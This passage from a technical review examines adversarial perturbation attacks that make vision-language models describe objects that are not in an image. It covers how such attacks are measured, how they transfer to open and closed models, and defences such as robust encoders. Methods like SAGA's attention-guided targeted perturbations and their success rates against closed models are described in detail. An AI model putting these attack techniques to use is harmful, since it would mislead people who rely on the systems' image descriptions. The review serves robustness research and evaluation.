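Together, the hallucination rate and preservation can separate invention from omission. An attack that makes the caption vaguer lowers preservation without necessarily raising the hallucination rate, while one that only adds objects raises the hallucination rate but need not lower preservation. Drift can't separate the two, because it increases whether the model invents a cat or stops mentioning the dog. Guesmi and Shafique include it to check that an attack hasn't avoided hallucination by making captions generic.

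The counts don't measure attributes or relations, so a change from "a closed door" to "an open door" has no effect on them. Replacing "car" with the synonym "automobile" can lower preservation because the original word is gone, but it shouldn't count as a hallucination, since the detector should find the automobile. Incoherent text can also be scored as hallucination. The caption that repeated "spider web" eight times names one object, and if the detector doesn't find it, the hallucination rate is 100%. A separate check for coherent language, like the one in the TokRA evaluation, would catch this.

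### Values that add up to exactly 1

Guesmi and Shafique report 24 pairs of hallucination and preservation scores, covering four methods of hiding an object, three models and two datasets. The two scores add up to exactly 1.00 in all but one pair. For the VIP attack on LLaVA-1.5 with ImageNet photographs, they are 0.48 and 0.62, which add up to 1.10.

The formulas don't require the two values to add up to 1. One divides by the number of objects in the attacked caption and the other by the number in the clean caption. Neither numerator counts new objects that the detector finds. The values would always add up to 1 if both captions named the same number of objects and the detector never found a new one. Averages over many photographs would be very unlikely to add up to 1, to two decimal places, in 23 of 24 cases.

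One set of values is probably 1 minus the other, although the paper doesn't say so. If the hallucination values were calculated from preservation, they measure how much of the clean caption disappeared and don't depend on the detector. The lower hallucination rates with BCR than with VIP would then show only that BCR kept more of the original objects in the caption. If the preservation values were instead calculated from hallucination, the hallucination rates could still be correct, but preservation would not be separate evidence.

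This seriously weakens the study's argument that gaps in the visual representation cause the model to invent content. Supporting that argument requires evidence that VIP adds more false objects than BCR does, but the main results may show only that VIP removes more true ones.

In the experiment that removed individual loss terms, the two values add up to between 0.86 and 0.95, so the researchers seem to have measured them separately there. But the hallucination rate for the full BCR method on InstructBLIP was 0.08 in that experiment, compared with 0.19 and 0.23 in the main results and 0.18 in the test of different layers. Different samples of photographs might explain the variation, but the paper doesn't address it. The example captions are still evidence that VIP can make a model invent content, such as the fire hydrant in the scene with pigeons, but they can't show how often this happens.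 Publishing the object counts for each caption would settle the question.

### A worked example

Suppose the clean caption of a photograph names a dog, a frisbee, grass and a tree. The attacked caption names a cat, a sofa, a lamp, grass and a tree. The detector can find only the lamp, the grass and the tree.

Three objects are new in the attacked caption: the cat, the sofa and the lamp. The detector finds the lamp, which the clean caption may simply have left out. That leaves the cat and the sofa as hallucinations out of five objects:

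$$\text{GH} = \frac{2}{5} = 40\%$$

The attacked caption keeps the grass and the tree, which are two of the four objects in the clean caption:

$$\text{GP} = \frac{2}{4} = 50\%$$

The two values add up to 90%. If the attacked caption hadn't mentioned the lamp, it would have named four objects, two of them hallucinated. Both values would then be 50%, for a total of 100%, as in the published results.

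The preservation value also depends on whether the formula counts the object the attacker wants to hide. Guesmi and Shafique describe preservation as a measure of the other content, but their formula counts every object in the clean caption. If the attacker wanted to hide the dog and the formula left it out, preservation would be 2/3 instead of 2/4.

The same caption would score differently on other measures. If the attacker's target was a cat, the VisInject judge should record an injection, but the sofa wouldn't affect that score. CHAIR would give an object hallucination rate of 100%, because the cat and the sofa are the only objects in the caption that belong to its 80 categories.

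If the attack had produced only "grass and a tree", preservation would still be 50%, because both attacked captions omit the dog and the frisbee, but the hallucination rate would be zero.

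## Which controls show that the attack caused the hallucination?

A model may report a sofa in an attacked photograph for reasons that have little to do with the attack. It might make the same mistake about the clean photograph, or about any noisy version of it. The sofa might really be there, or the judge might have misread the answer. Each explanation can be tested with a control.

### Asking again about the clean image

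The basic control, which comes from the three-part definition, is to ask the same question about the clean image in a new conversation with the same settings, so that natural hallucinations don't count as successes for the attack.

One answer about the clean image may not be enough, because many models choose their words partly at random. In one published Mirage example, LLaVA-1.5 described a clock tower, trees and a cloudy sky in the clean photograph, and added a person near the base of the tower when it captioned the attacked one. A single pair of captions can't show whether the model sometimes adds a person to the clean photograph too.

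Repeated sampling can show that the attack caused the hallucination. Researchers apply the attack's success criterion to pairs of answers to the same clean image, as Kim and colleagues did with MiniGPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test for text models, comparing two samples from the same model. Such samples can vary widely. *evalci* (2026) notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

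Sampling several answers per question also makes the results more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with right-or-wrong answers and questions of evenly spread difficulty. In that example, averaging two answers per question cuts the score's variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions the test happens to include.

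Comparing scores question by question also makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions. Two models' average scores would have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable, but 2 to 4 points would typically be enough if scores were averaged over repeated answers and compared question by question. The same reasoning applies when one model answers questions about clean and attacked images.

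Greedy decoding gives the same answer on repeated runs, but it doesn't remove the problem. If "yes" and "no" were nearly tied, a trivial change to the image could still change the answer. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can read the probability of "yes" directly, which Miller recommends when the model doesn't reason before answering. For captions, they can add random noise to the clean image and see how much the caption changes.

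### Random noise of equal size

If random noise increases hallucination as much as the attack does, the result shows only that the model handles noisy images badly. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise increased hallucination even in a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained to hallucinate less.

The noise should match the attack's typical pixel change as well as its maximum. PGD's fixed steps tend to push many pixel changes to the limits, −ε and +ε. Noise drawn uniformly between those limits has a typical (root-mean-square) size of only 58% of ε, so it is a weaker disturbance. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids this by changing each pixel by exactly 4/255 up or down at random. It tests 50 such patterns to match the attack's 50 steps.

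Adding noise to an attacked image is a different test from adding it to the clean image. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), an attack made a model describe a painting of sunflowers as a bird on a branch. With some added noise, the model described a bird sitting on a sunflower, and with more noise it described the painting again. This shows that noise can disrupt the attack, but it doesn't show what noise does to the clean image.

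### Mirage compared with noise

Wang and colleagues tested Gaussian noise at the same three budgets as Mirage, their attack on attention sinks. The table shows how much each changed the share of hallucinated sentences, in percentage points, with beam search.

| Model | Noise, 2/255 | Attack, 2/255 | Noise, 5/255 | Attack, 5/255 | Noise, 8/255 | Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | −2.57 | +2.01 | +0.36 | +5.50 | −2.00 | +3.88 |
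| LLaVA-1.5 | −2.25 | +0.64 | −0.50 | +2.74 | −2.23 | +5.45 |
| MiniGPT-4 | +5.22 | +3.29 | +2.98 | +2.89 | +0.57 | +6.46 |
| Shikra | +3.12 | +3.09 | −1.07 | +4.93 | −1.20 | +3.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that random noise has no significant effect on hallucination. But on MiniGPT-4 at 2/255, noise increased hallucination more than the attack did. The increase from noise was also very slightly larger on MiniGPT-4 at 5/255 and on Shikra at 2/255. The paper's comparison doesn't show this because it sets every noise result against the attack's best result across the three budgets. For MiniGPT-4, it compares noise's 5.22-point increase at 2/255 with the attack's 6.46-point increase at 8/255.

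The 5.22-point increase is probably due to chance. If noise made MiniGPT-4 hallucinate, more noise should have had a larger effect, but the increase shrank to 0.57 points at 8/255. With greedy decoding, noise at 2/255 lowered the model's rate by 1.55 points.

Across 36 combinations of model, budget and decoding method, noise raised the hallucination rate in 15 and lowered it in 21, for an average change of −0.5 points. This supports the conclusion that noise has no general effect.

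But the individual changes ranged from −5.0 to +5.2 points, so the measured rate can move by that much without any optimisation. Sampling error alone could explain most of this variation. According to *Beyond Hallucinations*, the test set has 200 images, and MiniGPT-4 wrote about four sentences for each. The difference between two rates near 58%, each based on about 800 sentences, has a 95% margin of error of almost 5 points. This rough estimate ignores pairing, which would narrow the margin, and the similarity between sentences in the same caption, which would widen it.

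The attack's 3.29-point gain on MiniGPT-4 at 2/255 is weak evidence by itself. The published tables give no standard errors, so readers can't tell which of the other small gains are reliable.

The full set of results is much more convincing. The attack increased hallucination in all 36 combinations, and increased it more than noise of the same budget did in 33. Its average lead over noise grew from 3.1 points at 2/255 to 4.1 at 5/255 and 7.6 at 8/255, where the attack was ahead in all 12 cases. The comparisons share images and clean captions, so they aren't independent, but chance would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. The optimisation seems to cause extra hallucination, though some individual results don't show it.

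### Answer length and fluency

An attack can change the hallucination rate just by changing the length of the captions. In one of the Mirage experiments, Wang and colleagues used clean images and stopped InstructBLIP's captions just before an attention sink. The average caption length fell from 103 words to 47, and the share of hallucinated words fell from 77% to 53%.

Length alone doesn't explain the result, because the cut-off point wasn't random. MiniGPT-4's captions also shrank, from 80 words to 51, but its share of hallucinated words fell only from 56% to 54%. Because the effect depends on the model, researchers can't correct for it with a fixed formula. They can score the same number of opening sentences from the clean and attacked captions, and report the full length separately.

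A fluency check, such as GPT-4's separate rating in the Mirage evaluation, prevents incoherent text from counting as false content. Refusals and vague answers need separate counts because they can pass this check, as a fluent reply like "I cannot make out this image" would.

### Checking that the object is absent

An attack that changes a model's answer from "no" to "yes" has corrected the model if the object is actually in the picture. Benchmark labels don't rule this out, because some are wrong. When Neuhaus and Hein re-annotated POPE, they found that 2.2% of the objects labeled absent in its adversarial setting were visible and another 7.3% were ambiguous. In the random setting, only 0.3% were visible. The objects that the original annotators missed included people behind glass and a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

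Label errors in the other direction hide hallucinations. In POPE, 9.3% of the objects listed as present were not in the image, so a model got credit for wrongly saying they were. After the corrections, the number of false yes answers in the random setting almost doubled for most models.

People should check both the clean and attacked images for the target object, because a perturbation can add visible traces of it. Ideally, they don't know which version they are looking at, can answer "unclear", and also see some images that do contain the object. GHOST's edits were meant to keep the object out of the pictures, but viewers still reported seeing it in 11% to 14% of their responses.

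### Comparing the judge with people

Wang and colleagues had two experts mark hallucinated content in captions that two of the models wrote with greedy decoding. The table shows the share of sentences marked as hallucinated, averaged across the two experts.

| Model | Judged by | Clean | Attacked, 8/255 | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Experts | 49.3% | 52.1% | 2.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | GPT-4 | 54.4% | 57.4% | 3.0 |
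| LLaVA-1.5 | Experts | 42.4% | 47.6% | 5.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4 | 45.2% | 53.0% | 7.9 |

The experts also found that the attack increased hallucination. Wang and colleagues describe the increases measured by the experts and GPT-4 as comparable, which is fair for MiniGPT-4. For LLaVA-1.5, the increase the experts measured was about a third smaller. The hallucination rate GPT-4 reported was 2.7 points above the experts' on clean images and 5.5 points above on attacked ones, so GPT-4 seems to have judged the attacked captions more harshly.

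The check compares only totals, so GPT-4 and the experts could have marked different sentences. It also leaves out the captions of images with random noise.

A judge that makes the same errors in both conditions distorts the comparison in a predictable way. Let θ be the true share of hallucinated answers, q₁ the share of hallucinations that the judge detects and q₀ the share of correct answers that it accepts. The judge's measured rate is then

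$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

If q₁ and q₀ stay the same, the judge's errors make the attack's effect look smaller than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both values from a sample labelled by both people and the judge, and includes the uncertainty from that sample in the confidence interval.

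The correction fails if the attack changes the judge's accuracy. Suppose 40% of answers are hallucinated both before and after an attack, and the judge detects 90% of them. It wrongly flags 10% of correct answers about clean images but 20% of correct answers about attacked ones, perhaps because the wording is stranger. The measured rate rises from 42% to 48% although the true rate is still 40%. Only one of the 12 gains listed for Mirage with beam search is larger than this false 6-point increase. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one correction for two models when judge quality differs between them, and the same applies to clean and attacked answers.

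*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges of harmful content, used to score text attacks, with 6,642 human labels. Judges that had agreed well with people on ordinary test sets often fell to near chance on answers produced under attack. Attacks that generated many answers and kept the best one were especially likely to be credited with false successes. If its errors were independent, a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate would label at least one of ten harmless answers harmful about 26% of the time.

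Some studies of hallucination report fuller checks:

- In *HALP* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 answers from VLMs, and GPT-4 matched their consensus in 97% of cases.
- *ClinHallu* (2026), a medical benchmark, compares two people with each other as well as with the judge. For visual hallucination, Cohen's kappa was 0.86 between the two people and 0.83 between a person and the judge, so the judge was almost as consistent with people as they were with each other.

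By contrast, Liu and Lao checked VisInject's judge only against another language model.

Percentage agreement can be misleading when hallucinations are rare. If people find hallucinations in 1% of answers, a judge that never reports one still agrees with them 99% of the time. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found that, in one category of medical answers, three models almost always gave the same label but rarely agreed on the exceptions.

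### Testing the saved file

During an attack, pixel values can be fractions, such as 120.4, but an ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole numbers. Rounding 120.4 to 120 erases the change if the clean value was 120. Cutting off the decimals is worse, since it turns even 120.9 into 120.

Rounding pixel values weakens an attack most when the perturbation budget is small. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) found that rounding could weaken its faint attacks on image classifiers, so it reported success only after rounding. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) also examines this gap between computed images and valid ones. *DMS* (2024) reduces the effect by using the gradient to choose which way to round each value.

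The model's software then resizes the saved image. Qwen2.5-VL's standard image processor blocks the gradient, so *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* replaced it with equivalent steps during the attack and used the original processor to test the result. *DiE-VL* (2026), which perturbs photographs to protect them from AI editing, includes resizing and JPEG compression in the optimisation and saves each image as an 8-bit PNG file before the test.

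Attacks vary widely in how well they survive image processing such as resizing, compression and blurring. *FAIRP* (2026) attacks VLMs that look up images in a database. Of 100 successful attack images, 74 still worked after resizing, compared with 93 to 96 after compression, blurring or cropping. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that find buttons on a screen. JPEG compression or mild blurring reduced its success rate on one model from 75% to below 21%. The attack wasn't optimised to withstand this processing, so a version that was might do better.

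The clean images need the same processing as the attacked images. In the *MissClick* tests, compression alone lowered one model's accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 79.3%, and an evaluation without this control would have attributed those extra errors to the attack. An attack that fails after compression may still have caused a hallucination in the original file, but the finding then applies only to that uncompressed file.

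### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers ask a model about 500 images that don't contain the object in the question. The model wrongly answers yes for 40 of the images when they are clean, 50 when random noise is added and 190 when they are attacked. The table compares its answers for the clean and attacked versions of each image.

| | Attacked: yes | Attacked: no | Total |
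|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: yes | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Clean: no | 155 | 305 | 460 |
| Total | 190 | 310 | 500 |

The raw rate is 190/500, or 38%. The paired difference is the number of answers that became wrong minus the number that became right, divided by all 500 images:

$$\frac{155-5}{500} = 0.30$$

This is an increase of 30 percentage points. Each image contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, so the standard error is

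$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{160/500 - 0.30^2}{500}} \approx 0.0214$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±4.2 points, or 25.8 to 34.2. Treating the clean and attacked answers as unrelated groups would widen it to ±4.9.

Four different rates can describe this one experiment:

| Result | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 190/500 | How often does the model report the absent object in an attacked image? |
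| 30 points | (155 − 5)/500 | How much does the attack raise the rate of false yes answers? |
| 33.7% | 155/460 | When the model is right about the clean image, how often does it give a false yes under attack? |
| 28 points | (190 − 50)/500 | How much more does the attack do than random noise of the same size? |

The 33.7% figure comes closest to the three-part definition of an induced hallucination, because it counts only claims that the model didn't make about the clean image. But some of those answers may have changed by chance. If the researchers asked the same questions about the clean images again and 10 of the 460 correct answers changed to yes, chance could account for about 2 of the 33.7 points.

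The 2-point gap between noisy and clean images is harder to interpret, because the totals don't show how many answers changed. If 10 answers became yes and none became no, the interval would be about ±1.2 points, and noise probably had an effect. If 30 became yes and 20 became no, the interval would be ±2.8 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

These intervals assume one question per image. Answers to several questions about the same image would be related, so the researchers would need clustered standard errors, which treat each image as a group. In Miller's data from ordinary language tests, clustering made the standard error up to three times larger.

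### A reporting checklist

- The four paired counts for clean and attacked answers, with a 95% interval for the difference
- The same counts for random noise at each budget and for a second run on the clean images
- The decoding method, the number of answers per question, and whether the result is the best of several budgets or attempts
- Answer length, with separate counts of refusals and incoherent answers
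- Who checked that the content was absent, which versions of the image they saw, and how many cases were unclear
- The judge's agreement with people, separately for clean and attacked answers
- The file format and resizing steps, with scores from saved images that all went through the same processing

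## Do the effects carry over to closed and defended models?

Most of the attacks described so far need the victim model's weights, and most of the victims had no defence. Attacks on closed models have to be transfer attacks, and some make the models describe content that isn't in the image, although the success rate varies widely. Defences can preserve much of a model's accuracy under attack, but researchers have rarely measured how much false content remains.

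### Why a perturbation works on another model

A perturbation transfers when the second model's encoder turns the altered pixels into similar wrong features. This is most likely when both models have the same encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* notes that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters has the same encoder as one with 72 billion. An attacker could therefore compute a perturbation on the small model and use it on the large one. The August 2026 study leaves transfer to future work.

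Two other experiments suggest that the encoder matters more than the language model. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5 photographs that had been perturbed at 4/255 against OpenFlamingo. The two models have the same CLIP encoder but different language models and connectors. LLaVA's CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human captions, fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5 on the transferred ones. OpenFlamingo's score fell from 79.7 to 8.3 on images perturbed against LLaVA.

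*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, from June 2026, kept the language model the same and changed the encoder. Perturbations computed on LLaVA with its usual CLIP encoder reduced that model's CIDEr caption score from 126.5 to 3.0 at 4/255. When three versions with encoders trained to resist attacks captioned the same perturbed images, their scores were within a point of their scores on clean images.

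That could just mean that the three encoders were robust. The reverse test is more informative because the ordinary CLIP encoder is easy to attack. Perturbations computed on AdvXL-G, an encoder trained separately from CLIP, reduced the ordinary model's score only to 122.9. Perturbations computed on FARE, a fine-tuned copy of CLIP, reduced it to 88.8, and to 44.9 at 8/255. Similarity between encoders therefore seems to matter even when the attacked model has no defence.

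All these scores measure lost caption quality rather than false content.

### Mirage on other open models

The Mirage attack's transfer results come closer to measuring false content. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on each of their four models and tested them on the other three. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of hallucinated sentences when the models used beam search. The budget was 5/255 for perturbations computed on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 and 8/255 for those computed on the other two.

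| Computed on | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on LLaVA-1.5 | Tested on Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | +5.50 | +3.68 | −0.20 | +3.19 |
| MiniGPT-4 | +6.05 | +6.46 | +1.22 | +5.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | +2.46 | +2.66 | +2.74 | +10.90 |
| Shikra | +4.57 | +2.73 | +5.15 | +3.36 |

InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share one encoder design, and LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra share another. Adversarial images transferred between models with the same encoder design raised hallucination by 6.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 points between models with different designs. This supports the researchers' view that the encoder matters.

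The largest rise, 10.90 points on Shikra, is four times the rise the same perturbations caused on LLaVA-1.5, the model they were computed for, and more than twice the best result from attacking Shikra directly with the same decoding method. Nothing about the attack explains why it should work better on a different model. Chance probably accounts for part of the rise, since it is the largest of 12 transfer results and random noise alone moved these scores by up to about 5 points.

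However, transfer in general seems real. In 11 of the 12 transfers, the attack raised hallucination more than random noise of the same budget did. The noise results from the previous section are a fair comparison here because random noise doesn't depend on a surrogate.

Wang and colleagues also tried the images on two closed models, and the effects were small. The share of hallucinated words rose by 3.40 points in GPT-4o mini and 5.32 points in Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with as much as 12.74 points in transfer between open models. Noise alone raised InstructBLIP's share by 5.29 points at 5/255, so a similar rise in a closed model is weak evidence of transfer without a noise control for that model. Both closed models date from 2024, and the results are little evidence of how their successors would respond.

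### SAGA and newer closed models

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models. In its targeted attack, SAGA, the attacker chooses a text and perturbs the image so that its features match those of the text in three CLIP models at once. A perturbation that works on all three is more likely to work on an unknown encoder than one that depends on the details of a single model.

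SAGA also controls where the pixels change. Before the attack, an open VLM captions the image, and the attacker records which regions the model attends to most. The attack starts with those regions and moves outward through a fixed sequence of 30 overlapping areas, with 10 steps on each. Kwak and colleagues found that changes in high-attention regions affected the loss more than changes elsewhere. Older methods pick regions at random, so they use some of the budget on regions that have little effect on the loss.

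The test used 1,000 photographs, attacked with a budget of 16/255. The target texts were captions of 1,000 other photographs, chosen at random. A language model scored how closely each caption of an attacked image matched its target text, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the results for the closed models.

| Closed model | SAGA | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 62% |
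| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12% | 9% |

This score measures false content better than a test that counts any change in the caption. The target text describes a different photograph, so a caption that matches it will usually mention things that aren't in the attacked photograph. Accidental matches are rare, since the weakest method in the comparison succeeded in at most 1% of cases on every model. But a score just above 0.5 may be only a partial match, and the judge compared texts without checking what a person would see in the image. At this budget, the average pixel value changed by about 7 brightness levels, so a human check for visible traces of the target would be useful.

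SAGA's 12% success rate on Luna, like other targeted success rates, counts only the false content that the attacker chose. The share of Luna's captions with some induced hallucination could be higher.

The success rate drops sharply from GPT-4.1 to Luna, but the cause is unknown. Luna may resist perturbations in general, or its encoder may be less like CLIP. An attack with better-matched surrogates could show which explanation is right. Newer models don't all have such low rates. SAGA succeeded on 56% of images with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 47% with Qwen3.8 27B, both open models. GHOST's edited images also transferred to closed models, but its edits are visible.

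No published transfer test appears to cover the strongest closed models of late 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are the newest closed models in the SAGA comparison, which includes no Claude model.

### Training the encoder to resist

Since the damage enters through the vision encoder, the most direct defence is to train an encoder whose features barely move when the pixels change slightly. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP*, does this by fine-tuning an existing CLIP encoder with the loss

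$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

Here φ is the encoder in training, $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original CLIP encoder, and z is a perturbed copy of the image x. At each training step, PGD searches for the perturbation that moves φ's features for z furthest from the original encoder's features for x. The training then adjusts φ to bring the two closer together. The method needs no labels and uses about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP. Because the features of clean images stay close to the originals, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

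Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the defended model using its own gradients, with 10,000 iterations per image. They used six target texts on 25 images each. With the original encoder, LLaVA-1.5 produced the target text every time, even when pixel changes were limited to 2/255. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it never produced the target text at limits of 2/255 or 4/255.

The protection weakens with larger perturbations. The June 2026 study retrained FARE at a higher image resolution and found that targeted attacks largely succeeded again at 8/255. Untargeted attacks cause damage at smaller perturbations. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports that a strong untargeted attack at 4/255 reduced the FARE model's CIDEr score on COCO from 117.3 to 35.1.

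Malik and colleagues argue that two passes through ImageNet are too little training against attacks. They trained LLaVA to work with the AdvXL encoders, which other researchers had trained against attacks from the start on web-scale data. With the larger encoder, the COCO score under the same attack was 76.6, about twice as high. But the model did worse on clean images: its COCO score was 110.4, compared with 126.5 for the original encoder, and its accuracy on questions about text in the images fell from 44.1% to 24.3%.

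*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reduced this loss of clean performance by using a version of the encoder that skipped a final round of ImageNet training. This version scored 120.3 on clean COCO images, against 121.3 for the original encoder in the same setup, and answered 39.0% of text questions correctly, against 42.9%. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, it scored 53.1 on COCO, against 1.6 for the original encoder.

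Also training the language model on attacked images improved the results slightly further. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training roughly halved the average caption score on clean images, and the model still scored zero under the strongest attack.

### The cost on clean images

The June 2026 study also ran POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about objects, on clean photographs. The mean F1 score was 86.35 with the original encoder, 77.06 with FARE and 74.33 with Sim-CLIP, a similar fine-tuning method. The study's own models scored between 83.42 and 84.80. The researchers say that training for robustness improves the model's grasp of the image, but this is true only in comparison with FARE and Sim-CLIP, because the original encoder scored highest.

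Nobody had manipulated these photographs, so the scores concern natural errors. They also mix invented objects with missed ones. The published accuracy makes it possible to separate the two, because half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present. If A is the accuracy, the recall r and the false-yes rate f are

$$r = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{1-F_1}, \qquad f = 2(1-A) - (1-r)$$

The last two columns of the table show these formulas applied to the results for POPE's adversarial setting. The AdvXL encoders are the two from *Robust-LLaVA*.

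| Encoder | Mean F1 | Present objects denied | Absent objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 86.35 | 20.0% | 8.4% |
| FARE | 77.06 | 34.3% | 8.6% |
| Sim-CLIP | 74.33 | 37.9% | 8.9% |
| AdvXL-H | 81.98 | 22.5% | 18.0% |
| AdvXL-G | 82.44 | 21.9% | 17.8% |

FARE's F1 is lower almost entirely because the model missed many more real objects. It invented absent ones about as often as before. The AdvXL encoders have better F1 scores than FARE, but models that use them confirmed absent objects about twice as often. Choosing between these two types of encoder by F1 would therefore favor the one that leads to more invented content.

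Schlarmann and colleagues also treat their POPE results as a measure of hallucination. F1 fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and 76.3 with the one trained at 4/255. F1 alone can't show whether these models, or the best models in the June 2026 study, invented more objects.

Combining encoders doesn't avoid the trade-off, because an attacker needs to fool only the weaker one. With both AdvXL-G and the original CLIP encoder, LLaVA's mean F1 recovered to 86.28. But at 4/255, under a weaker attack than the strongest one above, its COCO score was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for AdvXL-G alone.

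### Induced hallucination with a robust encoder

Neither these POPE scores nor the targeted success rates measure how often an attack makes a defended model report something that isn't in the image. In the June 2026 study, the three target texts were a web link, a request to reset a password and an insult, none of which is a claim about the image. Only one of the six target texts in *Robust CLIP*, about a person with side effects after vaccination, describes a scene.

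An attack can fail by this criterion and still cause a hallucination. In one example from *Robust CLIP*, the attack was meant to make the model output a warning to sell stocks. The model used an encoder from TeCoA, an earlier fine-tuning method. It captioned the clean photograph as a yellow train at a station and the attacked version as "a yellow bus" parked at a gas station. The researchers correctly counted this as a failed attack because the target text didn't appear, but the bus is an induced hallucination by the three-part definition. In the same set of examples, a black horse in the snow became a black dog in the caption. The published captions with FARE changed much less.

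FARE models can still invent content under an untargeted attack. *Robust-LLaVA* includes a photograph that its own model captioned as a woman sitting on a surfboard in the ocean, both before and after an attack at 4/255. The FARE model wrongly described a person on a bench at sunset even when the photograph was clean, and after the attack it described a black cat on a table.

These are selected examples, so they show that attacks can still induce hallucination despite the defence, but not how often. The low caption scores under attack suggest that serious errors remain common with FARE and are less common with the newer encoders.

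These defences were tested against attacks computed through the defended model, which is a demanding test, but the main attacks targeted the model's text output. TokRA would test the encoder more directly because it aligns an image's visual tokens with those of another photograph. An encoder that keeps its features stable should make TokRA harder, but we can't tell by how much from a result on ordinary Qwen models.

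### Defences at answer time

Some defences leave the model unchanged and work only when it answers. The simplest is to add random noise to every image. An adversarial perturbation depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes, which noise disrupts more than the ordinary content of a photograph. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, adding noise raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and had little effect on its scores on clean images.

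The researchers made the attack partly aware of the defence by averaging its loss over many noisy copies of the image, and the noise defence still helped. They caution that the result doesn't extend to attackers with full knowledge of the defence, and present noise as protection against attackers who don't know exactly how the image is processed before it reaches the model.

The effect on false content is less certain. Noise raised the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean images' features from 0.53 to 0.71, while a robust encoder kept it at about 0.95 without added noise. Partly restored features could still lead a model to mix real and false content. After some noise was added to the sunflower painting, for example, a model described it as a bird on a sunflower. Caption scores would rise even if the caption still mentioned the bird.

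Warning the model in the prompt that the image may be manipulated helped only slightly against the strongest attack. Decoding methods designed for natural hallucination, such as OPERA and VCD, had mixed results against Mirage.

*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search* (2025) describes a decoding method and also tests it on perturbed images. The researchers had noticed that a model that misread an attacked image could sometimes name the object when asked only about the left side. Their method first asks the model to list the objects at the top, bottom, left and right. The model then writes its answer one sentence at a time, with several candidates for each sentence. The method keeps the candidate that best matches both the list and, according to CLIP, the image.

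The comparison method uses only CLIP to choose among candidates. The perturbed images came from a transfer attack that followed the MultiTrust benchmark. The benchmark's untargeted task tests whether a caption identifies the main object. The table shows the scores after 100 and 500 attack steps.

| Model | CLIP only, 100 steps | Local search, 100 steps | CLIP only, 500 steps | Local search, 500 steps |
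|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.7 | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 78.0 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.4 | 65.4 | 61.5 | 64.2 |

The gains range from 0.1 to 4 points, and some may come from an uneven comparison. The stated setting is four candidates per sentence. In a separate test with four candidates, local search scored 47.7 for Qwen and 78.0 for Llama, the same as CLIP alone. The higher 100-step scores in the table match the results for six candidates. If the comparison method had only four, the advantage on those two models could come entirely from the extra candidates.

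The method also reduced errors on POPE and CHAIR, but those tests use ordinary photographs and measure hallucination that occurs without an attack. The MultiTrust score for the perturbed images doesn't separate invented content from omissions.

The attack used the encoders of other models, and it didn't account for how local search chooses the victim's sentences either. The list that guides the search comes from the same perturbed image, so an attacker who changed what the model reports in each part of the picture could corrupt the list too. The search would then favour sentences that repeat the false content.
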